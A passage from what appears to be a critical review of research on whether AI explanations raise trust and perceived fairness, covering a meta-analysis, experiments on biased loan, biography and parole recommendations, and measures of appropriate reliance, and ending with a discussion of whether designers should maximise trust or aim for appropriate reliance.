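Three of the researchers also had editorial roles in the publications where the papers appeared. Holzinger has been editor-in-chief of the journal since 2017, according to its *Journal History*, and he, Zhou and Chen were guest editors of the special issue that included the paper, *Fairness and Explanation for Trustworthy AI*. The paper lists Federico Cabitza, who is not one of its authors, as its academic editor. Holzinger was also one of four editors of the conference proceedings that included the shorter paper.

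## What other studies have found, and whether more trust is the right aim

Other researchers have also found that explanations raise trust, though on average by less than in the 2022 experiment. In several experiments that recorded people's decisions as well as their opinions, explanations changed how often people followed an AI system's advice but did not help them recognise bad advice.

### Do explanations raise trust?

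The broadest evidence comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis combining the results of earlier studies. Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 of the 1,305 results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared), compared with roughly 7 percent in the 2022 experiment. In an experiment where half the participants received explanations and half did not, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.4, compared with 0.65 for feature importance and 0.47 for examples in the 2022 experiment.

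The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, because so many studies went into it. But Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 percent, meaning that 78 percent of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. By a rough calculation from the spread they report, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much trust a particular designer would gain from a particular explanation.

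The meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis has some flaws. They give their main result once as 0.196 with a test statistic of 17.126 and once as 0.194 with a test statistic of 7.68. Only the first statistic fits the interval. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the benchmarks they use later. They also count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, but don't explain how they got correlations from these studies.

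More seriously, they don't report how many of the 90 studies were experiments. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, ran an experiment with 213 people and an imaginary egg cooker. Participants had up to five attempts per egg to get it soft-boiled by adjusting settings such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system suggested starting values that were slightly wrong. For the first three eggs, participants saw only these suggestions. For the next three, they also saw an explanation of which settings to change and within what range. The explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or text, with 71 people seeing each format.

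The share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 percent, and the average total score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2. Trust increased with all three formats, with no significant difference between them. The standard deviation of individual scores was about 10 points, so the rise of 2.6 points is about 0.26 standard deviations, roughly half the effect that examples had in the 2022 experiment.

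Explanations may not have caused all of that rise. The eggs without explanations always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they saw explanations, although the researchers varied the eggs to stop practice from helping. Participants may also have trusted the system more because it had helped them succeed, which would be reasonable. Explanations could not have raised trust in that way in the 2022 experiment, because the customers and patients were invented and there were no outcomes to show whether the system had been right.

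The 2022 experiment did not test empty explanations, which convey nothing about the system and might have raised trust about as much as the real ones did. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations could produce levels of trust similar to those for real ones.

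### Noticing unfairness and acting on it

Schoeffer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI system's recommendation and had an incentive to be accurate. The system's errors followed stereotypes; for example, it mistook female professors for teachers. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted gendered words in the biography, others saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third group saw none. The researchers trained two models on different vocabularies to produce the two kinds of explanation. Both models gave the same recommendations, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

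Participants rated the system as less fair when the explanations highlighted gendered words than when they highlighted job-related ones. They also overrode more of its recommendations when they thought it was unfair. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system with the gendered explanations than with the job-related ones, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study. But those overrides were no more accurate, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

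The overrides still affected men and women differently. Suppose the system labels 20 women as teachers, but 10 of them are really professors. A participant who suspects bias changes four of the labels to "professor" but can't tell which ones are wrong, so two changes are correct and two are mistakes. There are still 10 errors, but they are less one-sided, with eight professors labelled as teachers and two teachers labelled as professors.

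Something like this happened with the gendered explanations, and the gap between the error rates for men and women narrowed. With the job-related explanations, which made the system look fairer, participants followed more of the stereotyped recommendations and the gap widened.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that leaving out sensitive information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair outcomes. A system that doesn't use gender can still disadvantage women if it relies on something closely related to gender. This matters for the 2022 experiment, where participants may have rated the system as fairer because the explanations gave gender little weight.

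In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice that kind of bias. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, helped by a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, and for them the model marked down women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay. About 60 percent of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted.

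The chart made participants more likely to notice unfairness when it included gender, but not when it included the university. In both cases, participants who saw the chart approved significantly fewer women than those who didn't, which made their decisions less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction. Participants in every group still treated men and women more equally than the model alone did.

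The charts also made the decisions more accurate, but this is only limited reassurance because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data. Participants who followed the model's bias were therefore often counted as correct.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model approved women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, and that a ratio below 80 percent indicates discrimination. Some participants also learned which universities were women's colleges. When bias came through the university, participants who had both the charts and this information approved more women than before. But people with both charts and disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than people with neither. The disclosures seem to have undone the harm from the charts without adding a benefit. One participant said that "if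 the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The results on trust agree only partly with those from 2022. When the profile included gender, the charts generally did not change self-reported trust, except that participants agreed less that the system worked well, which is a sensible reaction to seeing a model penalise women. When bias came through the university, charts combined with full disclosure lowered trust, much as a low-fairness statement did in 2022.

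Without charts, however, telling participants about the gap in approval rates did not significantly change how fair they thought the model was. Timing is one possible reason this result differs from the 2022 one. Goyal and colleagues asked for the ratings after another ten loan decisions, while participants in 2022 rated fairness in the same task where they read the statement.

A warning about bias had a better result in a smaller experiment. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole. The researchers took criminal histories from a real American dataset and assigned each one equally to Black and white men and women. Ethnicity and sex therefore did not predict who would reoffend, and any difference in how participants treated the groups was their own bias. Everyone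 made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic showing how ethnically biased the AI supposedly was.

With the graphic, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. Much of this reduction may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced to favour no group. Adding the graphic made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations did alone. A warning may make people more careful, but the bias levels in the graphic came from a random number generator, so the experiment couldn't test whether people can correct a model that really is biased.

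Claims that explanations make AI fairer are much more common than good evidence for them. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) analysed such claims in 175 articles and found that many were vague, had no stated moral basis or overstated what explanation methods can do. They cite the 2022 journal paper. They ask researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness it improves, how and for whom. By that standard, Angerschmid and colleagues have evidence that two kinds of explanation made decisions seem fairer to students, but not that explanations would improve how an insurer treats its customers.

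### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers who study decisions often use *appropriate reliance* as their standard, which means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, in most of which participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their minds. It describes two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

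Anna, the loan officer, disagrees with the software on 30 applications. The figures are invented and show what might happen if explanations simply made her trust the software more.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Software right, Anna wrong at first (20 applications) | switches in 14 | switches in 18 |
| Software wrong, Anna right at first (10 applications) | holds firm in 6 | holds firm in 4 |
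| Correct final decisions | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Her relative AI reliance rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and her relative self-reliance falls from 0.6 to 0.4. She makes more correct decisions, but only because the software is usually right when they disagree. If it were right in 10 of these applications and wrong in 20, the same change in her behaviour would reduce her correct decisions from 19 to 17. She has become more willing to agree with the software but no better at judging when it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy gains in an experiment can arise this way.

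The review lists feature-based and example-based explanations, the two kinds that Angerschmid and colleagues tested, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. More promising methods include getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people must think about its advice before accepting it. These conclusions rest on a small number of experiments, 20 of which used people without relevant expertise. Seven used simulated AI systems, as the 2022 experiment did.

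Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. Someone may trust a system highly because its decisions tend to match their own views, whether or not those decisions are right. Even if Angerschmid and colleagues had reported how often participants accepted the system's decisions, readers could not have told whether that reliance was appropriate, because the customers were invented and had no real outcomes against which to check a premium.

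### Should designers aim for more trust?

Angerschmid and colleagues advise maximising trust. The main argument for this is that people who distrust a good system lose its benefits. Jakob Schoeffer, who ran the biography experiment, gives an example from breast cancer screening in his doctoral thesis, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023). In a 2022 study, a radiologist working with an AI system performed better than either did alone. A radiologist who distrusted the system and ignored it would lose that advantage. Such under-reliance has received less attention than over-reliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

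Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that even a system that passes every statistical test of fairness its developers chose may seem unjust to the people it affects, who will then not trust or accept it. An insurer with a fair system would therefore have good reason to explain it well. Explanations can also help people notice that a system is unfair, as Goyal and colleagues found with direct bias against women.

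The argument against aiming for more trust is that a method that raises trust in good systems may raise it just as much in bad ones. In one of his online studies, Schöffer found that people viewed a system more favourably the more information they received about it. He warns that a malicious designer could use this to win trust for a problematic system. Atf and Lewis found in a meta-analysis that explanations and trust are correlated, but they too advise designers to focus on making systems trustworthy instead of trying to manipulate how much people trust them.

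The screening example supports trust in systems that deserve it. If a system is accurate and fair, a designer who wants more trust and one who wants appropriate reliance would often do the same things. Their choices differ when the system is unfair. Disclosing the surcharge for men lowered trust in the 2022 experiment, so a designer who wanted to maximise trust and could not change the premiums would hide the surcharge, while one who wanted appropriate reliance would disclose it. Atf and Lewis use the term "trust enforcement" for winning trust by presenting selected information, which would include displaying a fairness statement only when it is favourable. They use "trust empowerment" for giving people everything relevant and letting them decide.

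Appropriate reliance is the better aim, but it is harder to apply to fairness than to accuracy. The usual measures need a correct answer, such as whether someone in a biography is a professor. Whether men should pay more for health insurance has no such answer. Some people would accept the higher price if men's treatment cost more on average, and others would object to any difference based on sex. Researchers would have to decide which view is right before they could call a participant's acceptance of the higher price over-reliance.

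Lindermayr and colleagues propose that a fair system should pass both a formal test of its workings and outputs and a survey of the people subject to its decisions. Their framework is still in development, and they have no data yet. In the biography experiment, participants gave different fairness ratings to systems that made identical recommendations, so a company might pass the survey by changing only its explanations. Lindermayr and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they want people's judgments to be informed and well calibrated, but the loan experiment suggests that giving people accurate information is often not enough.

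Asking the people affected would still fill a gap in the 2022 experiment, whose participants judged premiums that somebody else would pay. A man who had to pay the extra 30 euros himself might have rated the system differently.
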